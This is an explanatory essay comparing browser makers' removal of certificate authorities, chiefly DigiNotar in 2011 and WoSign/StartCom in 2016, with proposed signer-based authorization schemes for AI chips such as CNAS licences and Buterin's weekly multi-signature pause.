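# Removing untrustworthy certificate authorities as a precedent for removing holders of AI chip authorization keys

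## How browsers trust certificate authorities, and how AI chips would trust signers

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation whose digital signature a web browser accepts as proof that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would give a similar role to a few designated bodies, and advanced AI chips would run only as long as those bodies kept signing permissions for them. Such a scheme depends on its signers being trustworthy, and a signer can fail because an intruder has copied its key, its managers lie, or its staff no longer check what they sign.

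No one has removed a holder of AI chip authorization keys, but browser makers have been removing certificate authorities since 2011, some after break-ins and others for deception or carelessness. How much of that experience applies to AI chips depends on how similar the two systems are, starting with how a browser determines which signatures to accept.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one of them, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. Signing combines a message *m* with the private key and yields a short string *s*. Checking takes the message, the string and the public key, and gives a yes or a no:

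*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = valid or invalid

If anyone alters a single character of *m*, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a string that passes without the private key, so a stranger can rely on the result.

However, the check shows only that someone used the private key. A thief with a copy of the key can make signatures that are indistinguishable from the owner's. A public key also doesn't identify its owner, because it is only a number, and an impostor can generate one as easily as a bank can.

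Browsers use certificates to establish whose public key they have received. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to a name, such as a website's domain, between a start date and an end date. To check that signature, the browser needs another public key, and it must then establish whose key that is. The chain of checks has to end at a trust anchor, a public key that a device or program accepts without further proof and uses as the basis for trusting other keys.

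Browsers and operating systems ship with a list of trust anchors, called the root store. At Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, a team called the root program decides which CAs are on the list. In *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing*, Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld (2020) studied certificates collected from university and research network traffic between February 2012 and August 2019, together with CA certificates from public records. They found 793 certificates that had been in at least one of the root stores they tracked. This is more than any one browser held, because the count covers seven years and includes government and scientific-computing stores as well as browsers. Only 526 of the 793 had signed another certificate in the data. The remaining third could also be used to vouch for others, but the records show no certificates signed that way.

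### One visit to a website

Suppose a customer opens bank.example. The bank's server sends two certificates. The website certificate (also called a leaf) binds the name bank.example to the bank's public key and lists "Intermediate A" as its issuer. The other certificate binds the name "Intermediate A" to Intermediate A's public key and lists "Root A" as its issuer.

The browser now works upwards:

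1. It checks that the name in the website certificate matches the address the customer typed, and that the certificate has not expired.
2. It looks for a certificate whose subject is "Intermediate A", takes the public key from it, and uses that key to check the signature on the website certificate.
3. It looks for "Root A", finds it in its own root store, and uses that public key to check the signature on the intermediate certificate. Root A needs no outside signature. Its place on the list is the whole of its authority.
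4. It checks a signature that the server makes, with the bank's private key, over data from this particular connection. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so this step shows that the server holds the matching private key.

If every step succeeds, the page loads over an encrypted connection. The major browsers also require evidence that the certificate appears in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of issued certificates.

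The CA plays almost no part in the visit. When the bank applied for the certificate, the CA checked whether the applicant controlled bank.example, for instance by asking for a particular value to appear on the site. CAs use intermediates so that they can keep the root private key offline, in a vault, and do their daily signing with a key that is easier to replace if it is lost or stolen.

Now suppose that a different CA, one the bank has never dealt with, signs a certificate that binds bank.example to an attacker's key. This is misissuance, the signing of a certificate that the rules forbid, whether through error, intrusion or intent. To use the certificate, the attacker still has to get between the customer and the bank, for example by controlling the customer's network. The attacker then presents the false certificate, and the browser follows the chain up to "Root B", finds Root B in its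 store, and loads the page without a warning. The bank can't prevent this by choosing its own CA carefully, because the browser checks only whether some chain leads to some root in its store. A few CA certificates are technically limited to particular domains, but any other CA in the store can vouch for any site. So, as Hiller and colleagues put it, the security of the system depends on correct behaviour by all its CAs.

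### Revocation, distrust and replacement

In ordinary speech people "revoke a CA". The phrase runs together acts that different parties perform, with different reach.

Revocation cancels a single certificate before it expires. The CA that issued the certificate normally does this by publishing a list of cancelled certificates or answering live queries about them. Hiller and colleagues reported in 2020 that most software used neither method, because distributing the lists was burdensome and live queries told the CA which sites users were visiting. Browser makers responded by shipping their own short block lists, such as Mozilla's OneCRL and Google's CRLSets. Revocation by the issuer also assumes that the issuer is honest and knows what it has signed, which is unsafe to assume once an intruder has been using its key.

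Distrust is a root program's decision to stop accepting a CA's certificates, either entirely or from a set date. The browser maker deletes the root from its store, or adds a rule restricting it, and distributes the change in a software update without needing the CA's consent. The CA's private key still produces mathematically valid signatures, but updated browsers no longer accept them. Deleting a root makes these browsers reject every certificate under it at once, including those the CA issued properly to sites that did nothing wrong.

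Cross-signing can keep a CA trusted after a browser maker removes it. In cross-signing, a CA that is already in the root stores signs the key of one that is not, so that two certificates with different issuers exist for the same name and public key. Let's Encrypt, which became one of the largest CAs, began by relying on a signature from an older CA, IdenTrust, while its own application to the root stores was pending. If a browser maker deletes Root A, but Root B has also signed Root A's key, certificates under Root A can still chain up to Root B and be accepted. Hiller and colleagues found real cases in which valid paths survived a removal. Such paths are hard to track, and they counted more than 45 million for one intermediate certificate. They also warned that software other than browsers often accepts every CA certificate in the operating system's store and ignores revocations. A root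 program's announcement therefore only starts a removal, which is complete only when no valid path is left and the software in use has adopted the change.

Replacement means installing a new trust anchor where an old one was. The web seldom needs it after a distrust, because the affected websites can get new certificates from another CA whose root is already in browsers. If a device holds only one anchor, someone has to deliver a new public key to it, and the device needs a way to verify that key, usually by checking a signature against something it already stores. If it stores only the key that can no longer be trusted, it has no safe way to verify the new one.

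### What a chip would check

A chip authorization, also called a licence, is a signed, expiring permission without which an AI chip would stop or slow down. A signer is a body that holds a private key for issuing these permissions. The chip stores the signers' public keys, which are its trust anchors.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlined the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Each data-centre AI chip would contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's basic software was genuine and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip had a current licence from its manufacturer or a regulator. If a check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The licence would expire unless renewed periodically, as some commercial software licences do. CNAS was mainly concerned with export controls, and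 its licences could be specific to a chip. A signer could then decline to renew the licence of one smuggled chip, or of a chip whose owner refused a legally required inspection, while other chips kept running.

Chip authorizations and certificates use the same mathematics, but a certificate is a claim that a key belongs to a particular name, while an authorization permits a chip to operate. If a site has no valid certificate, the browser warns the user about that site and still works for others, whereas a chip without a valid authorization does little or no work for anyone.

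### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version with several signers in his January 2025 essay *d/acc*. He was responding to critics from the AI safety community who had told him that building defensive technology would be too slow if very capable AI was only a few years away. He preferred to regulate AI by making its users, deployers and developers legally liable. But if he became convinced that something more "muscular" was necessary, he wrote, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical period, to give people time to prepare.

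In his mechanism, industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives all three required signatures every week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them without military affiliation. They would be independent of the device, so the same three signatures would work for every machine in the world.

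That last property decides what a signer can and cannot do. In week *w* the bodies would sign one message, *m*, which in effect reads "hardware may run in week *w*" and contains no serial number, owner or country. With P₁, P₂ and P₃ as the signers' public keys and *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ as their signatures, a machine would run in that week only if

Verify(P₁, *m*, *s*₁), Verify(P₂, *m*, *s*₂) and Verify(P₃, *m*, *s*₃) are all valid.

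Once the signatures are public, anyone can copy them to any machine. Buterin suggested that the hardware could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, so that the signers could not pass them privately to a favoured customer. The signers could only authorize everyone or no one, whereas the signer of a CNAS-style licence can authorize individual chips.

Buterin wanted a signature that would work on every machine because he thought militaries were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He expected any ordinary regulation to exempt the military of the government that passed it, along with companies close to that military. Exemptions can easily be added one by one to a legal order to shut down, but they are hard to grant when the same signature authorizes every machine. He also argued that the mechanism would burden developers little until someone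 used it, and that the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending it to laptops. Inspectors could check hardware at random. Because the target was below 100%, nobody would need to force kill switches on consumers or impose draconian measures on small countries.

However, the all-or-nothing property does not bind a state that can have AI chips made without the trusted component or can remove it. Buterin's sketch offers only the random inspections as a safeguard against this. He described both liability and the hardware pause as imperfect stopgaps, and he thought that what takes a supercomputer at one date will probably run on a laptop five years later.

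A browser accepts a site's key if *at least one* root in its store heads a valid chain to that key, so any one trusted CA can vouch for almost any site without the others' agreement. Buterin's hardware follows the opposite rule and runs only if *every* signer has signed.

### What exists in late 2026

No scheme of this kind appears to be in use for AI chips, and no United States law requires one. In January 2024 CNAS wrote that AI chips had some but not all of the necessary components, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to provide adequate hardware security. It also noted that hardware licences of this type were already in use in some commercial settings. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) still treated licensing AI chips as an option that governments and developers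 might choose if the risks came to warrant it. They argued for working on it early because changes to chips take a long time to reach production.

The closest legislation is about knowing where chips are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced on 15 May 2025, would have the Secretary of Commerce set standards for "chip security mechanisms". In June 2026, Huizenga offered a longer text as an addition to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have some means of verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Periodic on-site inventories or attestations by an American company could be enough, as could a software check that estimates a chip's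 location by exchanging signals with a trusted server. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

The June text also may not be read as directing the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip authorization can hinder a chip's functioning, so the act as Huizenga drafted it would not mandate one. But the clause does not forbid the department to require such mechanisms, and a neighbouring clause leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged.

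The act was close to passage in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The Senate had put it into its version of the defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed sources as saying that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the final bill, with minimal changes. Congress had not yet published or passed that bill, so it was unknown whether the kill-switch clause had survived. Meanwhile, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to adopt software that can track the chips' location for government audits. As Eastland describes it, this software does not make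 the chips' operation depend on anyone's signature.

### Four questions for every case

Browsers' removals of certificate authorities differ in cause and scale, and removals under an AI chip scheme would differ from all of them. The same four questions apply to each.

- **Detection.** How does anyone outside the signer find out? A CA whose systems an intruder has entered may not know it, or may know and keep quiet. It matters who saw the evidence first, and how long the bad signatures had been in circulation by then.
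- **Removal.** Can anyone make the devices stop accepting the signer's signatures, how fast, and on how many of them? This practical ability, removal power, is different from the legal right to dismiss a signer. A treaty body could expel a member while every chip in the world went on checking signatures against that member's public key.
- **Replacement.** What takes the signer's place, how does a new key reach the devices, and what happens in the meantime to the people who relied on the old one?
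- **Who decides.** Who holds removal power, under what rules, and who can overrule them? On the web a handful of browser and operating-system makers hold it. Buterin's essay names neither the three international bodies nor anyone with authority over them.

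## DigiNotar, 2011: a hacked authority that kept silent

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority founded in 1998 as a collaboration among notaries. It sold website certificates that browsers accepted worldwide, certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for Dutch government services, including a login service for citizens. In July 2011 an intruder used its servers to sign hundreds of certificates in the names of Google, Facebook, the CIA and others. DigiNotar found out within ten days and kept it secret. By the end of September the browser makers had removed it and a court had declared it bankrupt.

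Most of the detail comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar called in on 30 August. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), by Fox-IT's chief executive, sets out what his team learned in its first week. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the full account, came out a year later and draws on disk copies from 265 of DigiNotar's computers.

### From a web server to the signing machines

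DigiNotar had protected its signing machines well against physical intruders. They were in a room that opened only with a hand scan and a PIN. The private keys were stored in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and does not release its keys unencrypted. An employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a code before the module would use a key. The servers that sent it signing requests were on a network segment with no direct connection to the internet.

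According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, the intruder got in on 17 June 2011 by taking over two of DigiNotar's public web servers, which were running an outdated program with known security holes. A configuration file on one server contained the password to a database in the office network, and the firewall allowed the connection. On 1 July the intruder reached the secure segment, by a route the investigators did not establish, and could then operate the signing servers by remote desktop. Prins found that all these servers belonged to one Windows domain with a weak password, so a single login gave access to all of them.

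The intruder spent the next week learning the signing software. The first attempts to forge a certificate, on 2 July, failed. At 13:05 on 10 July, one succeeded and produced a certificate valid for every address under google.com. By midnight the intruder had forged 283 certificates, and bursts of 124 each on 18 and 20 July brought the known total to 531. They carried 53 different names, among them Skype, Twitter, Microsoft's update service, the CIA, Mossad and several rival CAs.

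The intruder could do this without copying a private key. Several of DigiNotar's keys were always active because its servers used them to sign new lists of revoked certificates automatically. Anyone who controlled such a server could send a different document to the hardware module that held the keys and get a valid signature back. The module protected the keys against theft but not against use by an intruder, and a chip authorization key in a similar module would be exposed in the same way.

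### Discovery on 19 July

DigiNotar had a daily check that compared the certificates its servers had issued with the orders in its back office, but the check had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it found certificates that nobody had ordered.

Some accounts put the discovery a month earlier. *Operation Black Tulip* (l33tdawg, 2011), on the security news site HITB, says that DigiNotar noticed the incident on 19 June and apparently did nothing about it. The date probably comes from the timeline at the end of Prins's interim report, which gives 19 June. But the body of the report gives 19 July, which must be right because in June there were no forged certificates for the check to find. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also give July, as did DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO. The interim report also misdates the revocation of the google.com certificate by a month, giving 29 July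 instead of 29 August.

DigiNotar immediately revoked 128 certificates, then 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July, and it hired an outside security firm. On 28 July staff learned that someone in Iran had been checking the status of forged certificates. Even so, by the end of the month they believed the incident was under control.

DigiNotar did not warn the people at risk. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the failure to report promptly to customers or government authorities first among the problems in the case. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had a particular grievance because 17 of the forged certificates were for addons.mozilla.org, its site for browser extensions. In a statement of 30 August, which a reader copied beneath Mozilla's first announcement, VASCO said that DigiNotar had followed all relevant rules and procedures,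 and that an external audit had concluded in July that every forged certificate had been revoked.

That conclusion was wrong. DigiNotar had kept quiet about the break-in, and it was unaware of the forged certificate that would do the most damage.

### The attack in Iran

The certificate was for google.com and was signed on 10 July. From 4 August someone used it on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker had most likely steered the users' traffic to a false site by sending floods of false answers to the servers that translate site names into network addresses. Those servers would then have stored the answers and passed them on for a while, which would explain why the attack came in waves.

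Many of the victims' browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still good. DigiNotar's status server had no record of it, and the standard at the time prescribed the answer "good" for unknown certificates. The server returned that answer 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses.

The number of people is uncertain, since several can share an address and one person can use several. Older software such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent the queries used for the count, so its users are missing from it. The two reports differ on how many of the addresses were in Iran. Prins put the share above 99%. The final report gives 95%, but it gives the same figure for the share of queries, and elsewhere it mentions only about 6,000 addresses abroad, which would be 2%. The difference hardly matters, because most of the foreign addresses that Fox-IT sampled belonged to services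 that relay other people's traffic, and Iranians may well have been using them.

The attacker could have stolen a Gmail password, or the cookie that keeps a user logged in, from anyone whose connection they intercepted. With either, the attacker could read stored mail and ask Facebook or Twitter to send a password reset to the same mailbox.

### How Chrome noticed

On 28 August a Gmail user, a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline, asked on a Google support forum whether he was under attack. Chrome had refused to open Gmail and had shown him a certificate warning.

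For Google's own sites, Chrome ran a check that other browsers lacked. Besides verifying the chain of signatures, it compared the keys in the chain with a built-in list of the keys expected for Google, a technique called pinning. The forged certificate had a valid chain but failed the comparison because DigiNotar's keys were not on the list.

The German government's computer emergency team told its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT.NL, about the forged certificate. GOVCERT.NL contacted DigiNotar on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate at 19:09 that evening. Google also told Mozilla about the forgery. Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) announced on 29 August that Chrome had protected its users and would disable DigiNotar while investigations continued.

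Fifty days had passed since the certificate was signed, and the alarm had come from a user and a browser maker. This took a good deal of luck, because the attacker had chosen to impersonate the one company that also made a browser with a list of its own keys. Such a list doesn't protect sites that are not on it, and Daniel Veditz of Mozilla said at the time that building keys into the browser "doesn't scale". DigiNotar's status server had also answered "good" to queries about eight other certificates that the investigators could not identify. Those queries may have come from smaller attacks or from the intruder's own tests. Certificate Transparency, which came later, lets anyone search for forged certificates without relying on a browser to detect them.

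### Why revoking the known forgeries was not enough

Mozilla had handled a similar break-in differently a few months earlier. In March 2011 an intruder obtained forged certificates through Comodo, a much larger CA, and left as a signature a Persian phrase that Fox-IT later also found on a DigiNotar server. Mozilla blocked the forged certificates but kept Comodo in its root store. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it immediately, whereas DigiNotar had said nothing, nobody knew how many forgeries existed, and attackers were already using them.

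Nobody could work out how many certificates had been forged, because DigiNotar's signing servers kept their logs on their own disks. The intruder had administrator rights on all eight servers and had deleted or altered records. On the server that signed government certificates, someone, presumably the intruder, had switched off logging for eight hours on 2 July. A suspicious log entry is some evidence of forgery, but Hoogstraaten and colleagues stressed that a log without one does not rule forgery out.

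The figure of 531 is therefore a minimum. The investigators counted log entries with conspicuous names, so they would have missed a forged certificate in the name of an ordinary Dutch company. They had the actual certificate for only 333 of the 531. For the other 198 they had only a log entry without the serial number, which a CA needs to revoke a certificate. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate. The google.com certificate shows how unreliable DigiNotar's records were. Its serial number survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT recovered, and to revoke it DigiNotar first had to make a second certificate with the same number.

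Fox-IT's first remedy, from 1 September, was to have DigiNotar's status server return "revoked" for every serial number that did not appear in the company's order records. This cancelled the unknown forged certificates without anyone having to list them, at least for software that checked the server.

It could not detect a forged certificate that reused a genuine one's serial number, however. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the signing software might have been able to produce a certificate with the same name, serial number and dates as a genuine one, but with the intruder's public key inside. A status query contains only the serial number, so the server would have replied "good" to both. An intruder who can choose a certificate's contents can also backdate it to get around a cut-off date, such as the one in Firefox's first update, which let users click past the warning for DigiNotar certificates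 dated before July and blocked later ones outright.

The argument for removing the whole signer is that a browser that went on accepting any of DigiNotar's certificates would have had to guess which were genuine. DigiNotar could not supply a complete list of the forged certificates for browsers to block, or a reliable way to recognise the genuine ones so that browsers could keep those and block everything else.

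Hoogstraaten and colleagues cleared only the CA that issued certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder had taken over its server too, but the server's log had no activity in those weeks. The investigators also relied on DigiNotar's own statement that the smartcard for that CA's key had been in a vault throughout. DigiNotar had no record of when the smartcards for its other keys were in the module. If someone had kept a paper record, the investigators might have been able to clear more of the keys.

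### The removal

Mozilla announced on 29 August, the day it heard from Google, that new versions of Firefox would stop trusting DigiNotar's root because the extent of the forgery was unclear (Nightingale, 2011, *Fraudulent \*.google.com Certificate*). The new versions came out late the next day, and existing users were to get an update notice within another 24 to 48 hours.

The first update left a gap, because other CAs might have cross-signed DigiNotar's keys. Mozilla fixed this on 6 September by marking the root and several intermediates as explicitly distrusted (*Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates*, 2011). Microsoft also had to issue another update to block cross-signed DigiNotar intermediates, as Frantzen noted in *More DigiNotar intermediate certificates blocklisted at Microsoft*. Adobe's document software had a separate trust list, and Adobe was still preparing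 to remove DigiNotar from it when US-CERT, the American government's emergency response team, circulated the browser makers' notices.

Some readers of Mozilla's announcements thought it had gone too far. One complained that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner at the expense of many innocent DigiNotar customers, and proposed that another competent body take temporary control of DigiNotar instead. Veditz answered that a new operator could not recall the forged certificates already circulating. Within days the Dutch state did take control of DigiNotar and still had to give up its certificates, which supported his point. He also argued that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. This second argument is less convincing, because the other browser makers were removing DigiNotar too.

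### The government's certificates

DigiNotar's certificates for Dutch public services chained up to a root that belonged to the Dutch state, through an intermediate that DigiNotar operated. If a browser maker had deleted only DigiNotar's own root, those certificates would have kept working.

Firefox's block was broader and would have blocked DigiNotar's government certificates too, so the Dutch government asked Mozilla for an exemption. GOVCERT.NL assured Mozilla that DigiNotar issued these certificates separately from its others and that the intruder had not reached them. VASCO likewise called the government business "completely unaffected". Mozilla agreed, and a programmer added the exemption to Firefox with the comment "By request of the Dutch government". In Mozilla's public bug tracker, one reviewer asked for different wording because the comment suggested that Mozilla had yielded to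 pressure. In *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root*, Markham (2011) defended the decision on Mozilla's behalf, writing that other browsers were doing the same but their technical methods made an explicit exception unnecessary. Veditz told a reader that Mozilla had no evidence against these certificates, but added, "Like you I have my doubts".

The assurance lasted a few days. On 2 September Fox-IT's preliminary findings showed that the intruder had broken into the server that signed the government certificates. Prins had no proof that a government certificate had been forged, but he could not explain two serial numbers on that server. Faced with the same uncertainty as the browser makers, the state reached the same conclusion. On 3 September it publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and a director acting for the state took charge of the company's operations. Mozilla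 dropped the exemption and shipped the change on 6 September. For about a week, Firefox had rejected DigiNotar's other certificates but still accepted the government ones, which were signed on a server the intruder had first entered on 1 July.

The state's root stayed in the browsers, and DigiNotar's was only one of the intermediates beneath it, so the government services needed new certificates but no new trust anchor. Every affected site still had to get and install a new certificate, and someone had to tell the operators. Mozilla used a survey of web certificates by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, to identify the operators. It then tried to contact them one by one with help from its Dutch translators and Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group.

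On 14 September, the Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures. The company filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and the court in Haarlem granted it the next day. According to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, the government's withdrawal of trust forced the bankruptcy. The withdrawal probably did trigger the bankruptcy, but Mozilla had already removed DigiNotar's root by then, and a CA can sell little once its certificates produce browser warnings.

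DigiNotar failed before all its certificates had been revoked. The government certificates and those for legal signatures were not formally revoked until 28 September, 25 days after the state had withdrawn its trust in them, and most of the other public ones not until 1 November. Even then the tax administration kept the certificates it used for its own traffic, adding security measures and accepting what Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe as a minimal remaining risk. The investigators never examined two of DigiNotar's computers, because doing so would have meant switching them off and the tax and customs service could not do without them for that long.

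## WoSign and StartCom, 2016: deception exposed by public records

In 2011 website owners had no way to look up which certificates the world's CAs had issued for their sites. After DigiNotar's forged google.com certificate was discovered, largely by luck, Google engineers created the public logs of Certificate Transparency (CT). Cloudflare, an American company that runs network services for websites and operates some of the logs, explains in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that CT is meant to detect misissuance after it happens, not to prevent it directly.

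In 2016 the logs were still incomplete, but they helped to expose WoSign, a Chinese CA whose own managers were breaking the rules. WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban and had bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, without telling the browser makers. It denied both the backdating and the purchase.

### How Certificate Transparency works

A certificate normally enters the logs before the CA has finished making it:

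1. The CA prepares a draft with the same contents as the future certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. It sends this draft to several logs, which independent organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is a signed and dated promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
3. The CA copies the SCTs into the certificate and signs it. An embedded SCT is therefore always older than the CA's final signature.
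4. The log adds the entry to its public record.
5. When a browser receives the certificate, it checks the SCTs. Many modern browsers reject a certificate without SCTs from at least two logs.
6. Website owners, or monitoring services that they use, search new log entries for their names. If they find a certificate they did not order, they can raise the alarm.

This is useful only if a log's operator can't quietly delete or alter an entry. The safeguard is a hash tree. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. For a log with four certificates, *c*₁ to *c*₄, the operator first computes the hash of each one, *h*₁ = *H*(*c*₁) and so on, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

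*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*R*₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The operator signs and publishes *R*₄, which depends on every certificate in the log. To prove that *c*₃ is included, the operator only has to supply *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The person checking computes *h*₃ from the certificate, then *h*₃₄, then *R*₄, and compares the result with the published value. This proof of inclusion stays short as the log grows, needing only about 30 hashes for a log with a billion entries.

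Suppose the log then grows to six certificates. Its new top value is

*R*₆ = *H*(*R*₄, *h*₅₆), where *h*₅₆ = *H*(*h*₅, *h*₆)

Anyone who kept *R*₄ can ask for *h*₅₆, do this calculation and compare the result with the operator's published *R*₆. If the two match, the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered *c*₂ in the meantime, they would not match. This proof of consistency makes the log append-only. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the principle is the same.

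A dishonest log operator could still show one tree to monitors and a different one to a victim. Each tree would pass its checks, and the fraud would be detected only if the monitors and the victim compared the trees' top values. Asking for SCTs from logs with different operators makes this harder, because the operators would have to collude.

CT can't stop a CA from signing a bad certificate. A log doesn't check whether the applicant controlled the domain, so it records a forged certificate just as it would a genuine one. The attacker can use the forgery until somebody notices the entry and a CA or browser maker acts. Software that doesn't require SCTs will also accept certificates that aren't in any log. Chrome required much less in early 2016 than it does now. WoSign needed SCTs only for its "extended validation" (EV) certificates, for which a CA checks the company's legal identity and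 which Chrome displayed in a special way.

### A ban that relied on the CA's own date

A CA signs a hash of the certificate, not the full text. If an attacker can construct a harmless certificate and a fraudulent one with the same hash, the CA's signature on the first will also be valid on the second. By 2014 the hash function SHA-1 was no longer secure enough to rule this out. The Baseline Requirements, the common rules for issuing publicly trusted website certificates, therefore banned CAs, starting 1 January 2016, from issuing certificates with SHA-1 signatures.

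The CA chooses a certificate's start date, called notBefore, and the cryptography doesn't require it to match the date of signing. Browser makers enforced the ban with code that rejected SHA-1 certificates with a start date in 2016 or later. A CA that signed a SHA-1 certificate in March 2016 could get it past that code by dating it December 2015.

Some businesses had good reason to want such a certificate. Payment companies in particular had old terminals that could not handle the replacement, SHA-256. In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay openly asked for an exception, and the browser makers reluctantly let the CA Symantec issue the eight certificates it needed. Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, attended the meeting in Scottsdale, Arizona, where CAs and browser makers discussed the request at length, so he almost certainly knew that the browser makers took the ban seriously.

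### The "Macau certificates"

The investigation began with a different fault. On 17 August 2016, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). The certificate dated from June 2015. A WoSign customer, Stephen Schrauger, had found that after proving control of one domain, he could add others to his order without any check. He tried this on GitHub, where he controlled only a user page, and received a certificate for github.com.

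According to Mozilla's list *CA/WoSign Issues*, WoSign's staff noticed the GitHub certificates the following day, because "github" was on their list of sensitive names, and revoked them. They did not look for other bad certificates, although the same order system had produced more and went on doing so for two months. WoSign later counted 33 bad certificates.

Gervase Markham, who led Mozilla's investigation, made the matter public a week after GitHub's complaint. In *Incidents involving the CA WoSign*, Markham (2016) also reported that the security company Computest had tested StartCom's new automatic issuing service in June. When the testers changed one value in their request, the service returned a certificate from WoSign. It had a SHA-1 signature and a start date of 20 December 2015, six months earlier. In a bug report that Wilson opened under the title *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and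 backdated the issuance date*, WoSign said this was the day it had stopped using the code. Markham replied that, if so, it was unclear how StartCom had deployed code that WoSign had abandoned.

Mozilla's investigators then searched public archives for WoSign certificates with the same date and found 62, which they called the "Macau certificates" after the Macau anniversary that China marks on 20 December. Mozilla's report *WoSign and StartCom* gives two main reasons to think the date was false.

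One piece of evidence is the time of day at which the certificates' validity began. WoSign used a particular template, with a fixed expiry time, for some of its SHA-1 certificates, and its staff evidently approved these by hand. Nearly all the start times fell within the Chinese working day, with a visible gap for lunch. But the 62 start times on Sunday, 20 December 2015 were scattered over the full 24 hours. Either staff had worked through that Sunday and approved a record number of requests, or the software had filled in the date later.

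The other reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on guesses about office hours. Six of the certificates were EV certificates with embedded SCTs dated 10 to 28 days after the certificates' start dates. WoSign had issued 898 EV certificates with embedded SCTs, and the gap was no more than 51 hours for any of the others. Three of the six had SCTs dated 4, 5 and 18 January 2016, according to Mozilla's issue list. An embedded SCT has to exist before the CA signs the certificate, so WoSign must have signed those three after the ban took effect.

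Mozilla also suggested, more tentatively, that the backdating had continued until at least June. For many of the 62, it had found a SHA-256 certificate for the same site with a 2016 date, and it thought WoSign might have issued both together. This is weak evidence, since a customer could have come back later for a new certificate. When the report came out, a reader, Andrew Ayer, pointed out that one of these supposed pairs had different public keys. Markham corrected the wording and said the case did not depend on the pairs.

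WoSign responded in mid-September. It admitted misissuing the six certificates with SCTs, which it blamed on delays and a software bug, and Computest's two. Others already had proof that these eight were misissued. WoSign maintained that it had properly issued all the rest in 2015.

### The Tyro certificate

A certificate from StartCom made the remaining denials hard to believe. Tyro, an Australian payment processor, normally bought its certificates from GeoTrust, a brand of Symantec. Its SHA-1 certificate for \*.tyro.com was valid until 7 June 2016, and GeoTrust issued a SHA-256 replacement in late May. On 8 June, a new SHA-1 certificate for \*.tyro.com appeared in the CT logs. StartCom had issued it with a start date of 20 December 2015.

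If that date was genuine, Tyro had gone to an unfamiliar CA just before Christmas for a certificate it did not need or use until its old one ran out six months later. StartCom's website was also closed for an upgrade that day. Mozilla thought it more plausible that Tyro had discovered in May that it could not get another SHA-1 certificate from GeoTrust without using the browser makers' exception process, and that StartCom had helped by backdating one. The certificate and a companion for \*.test.tyro.com also combined an old StartCom issuing certificate with WoSign's style of serial number and WoSign's fixed expiry time. Mozilla knew of no other StartCom certificates with that combination.

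Readers strengthened the argument within two days. In the public discussion that Markham (2016) opened, *WoSign and StartCom*, one reader linked to a notice, apparently from Tyro, that a trade blog had published on 2 June. The notice warned that Tyro's certificate was about to expire and that shop tills running old versions of Windows XP could not accept the new one. Rob Stradling of Comodo, a rival CA, observed that Tyro would be unlikely to have sent this notice if it already had a SHA-1 certificate.

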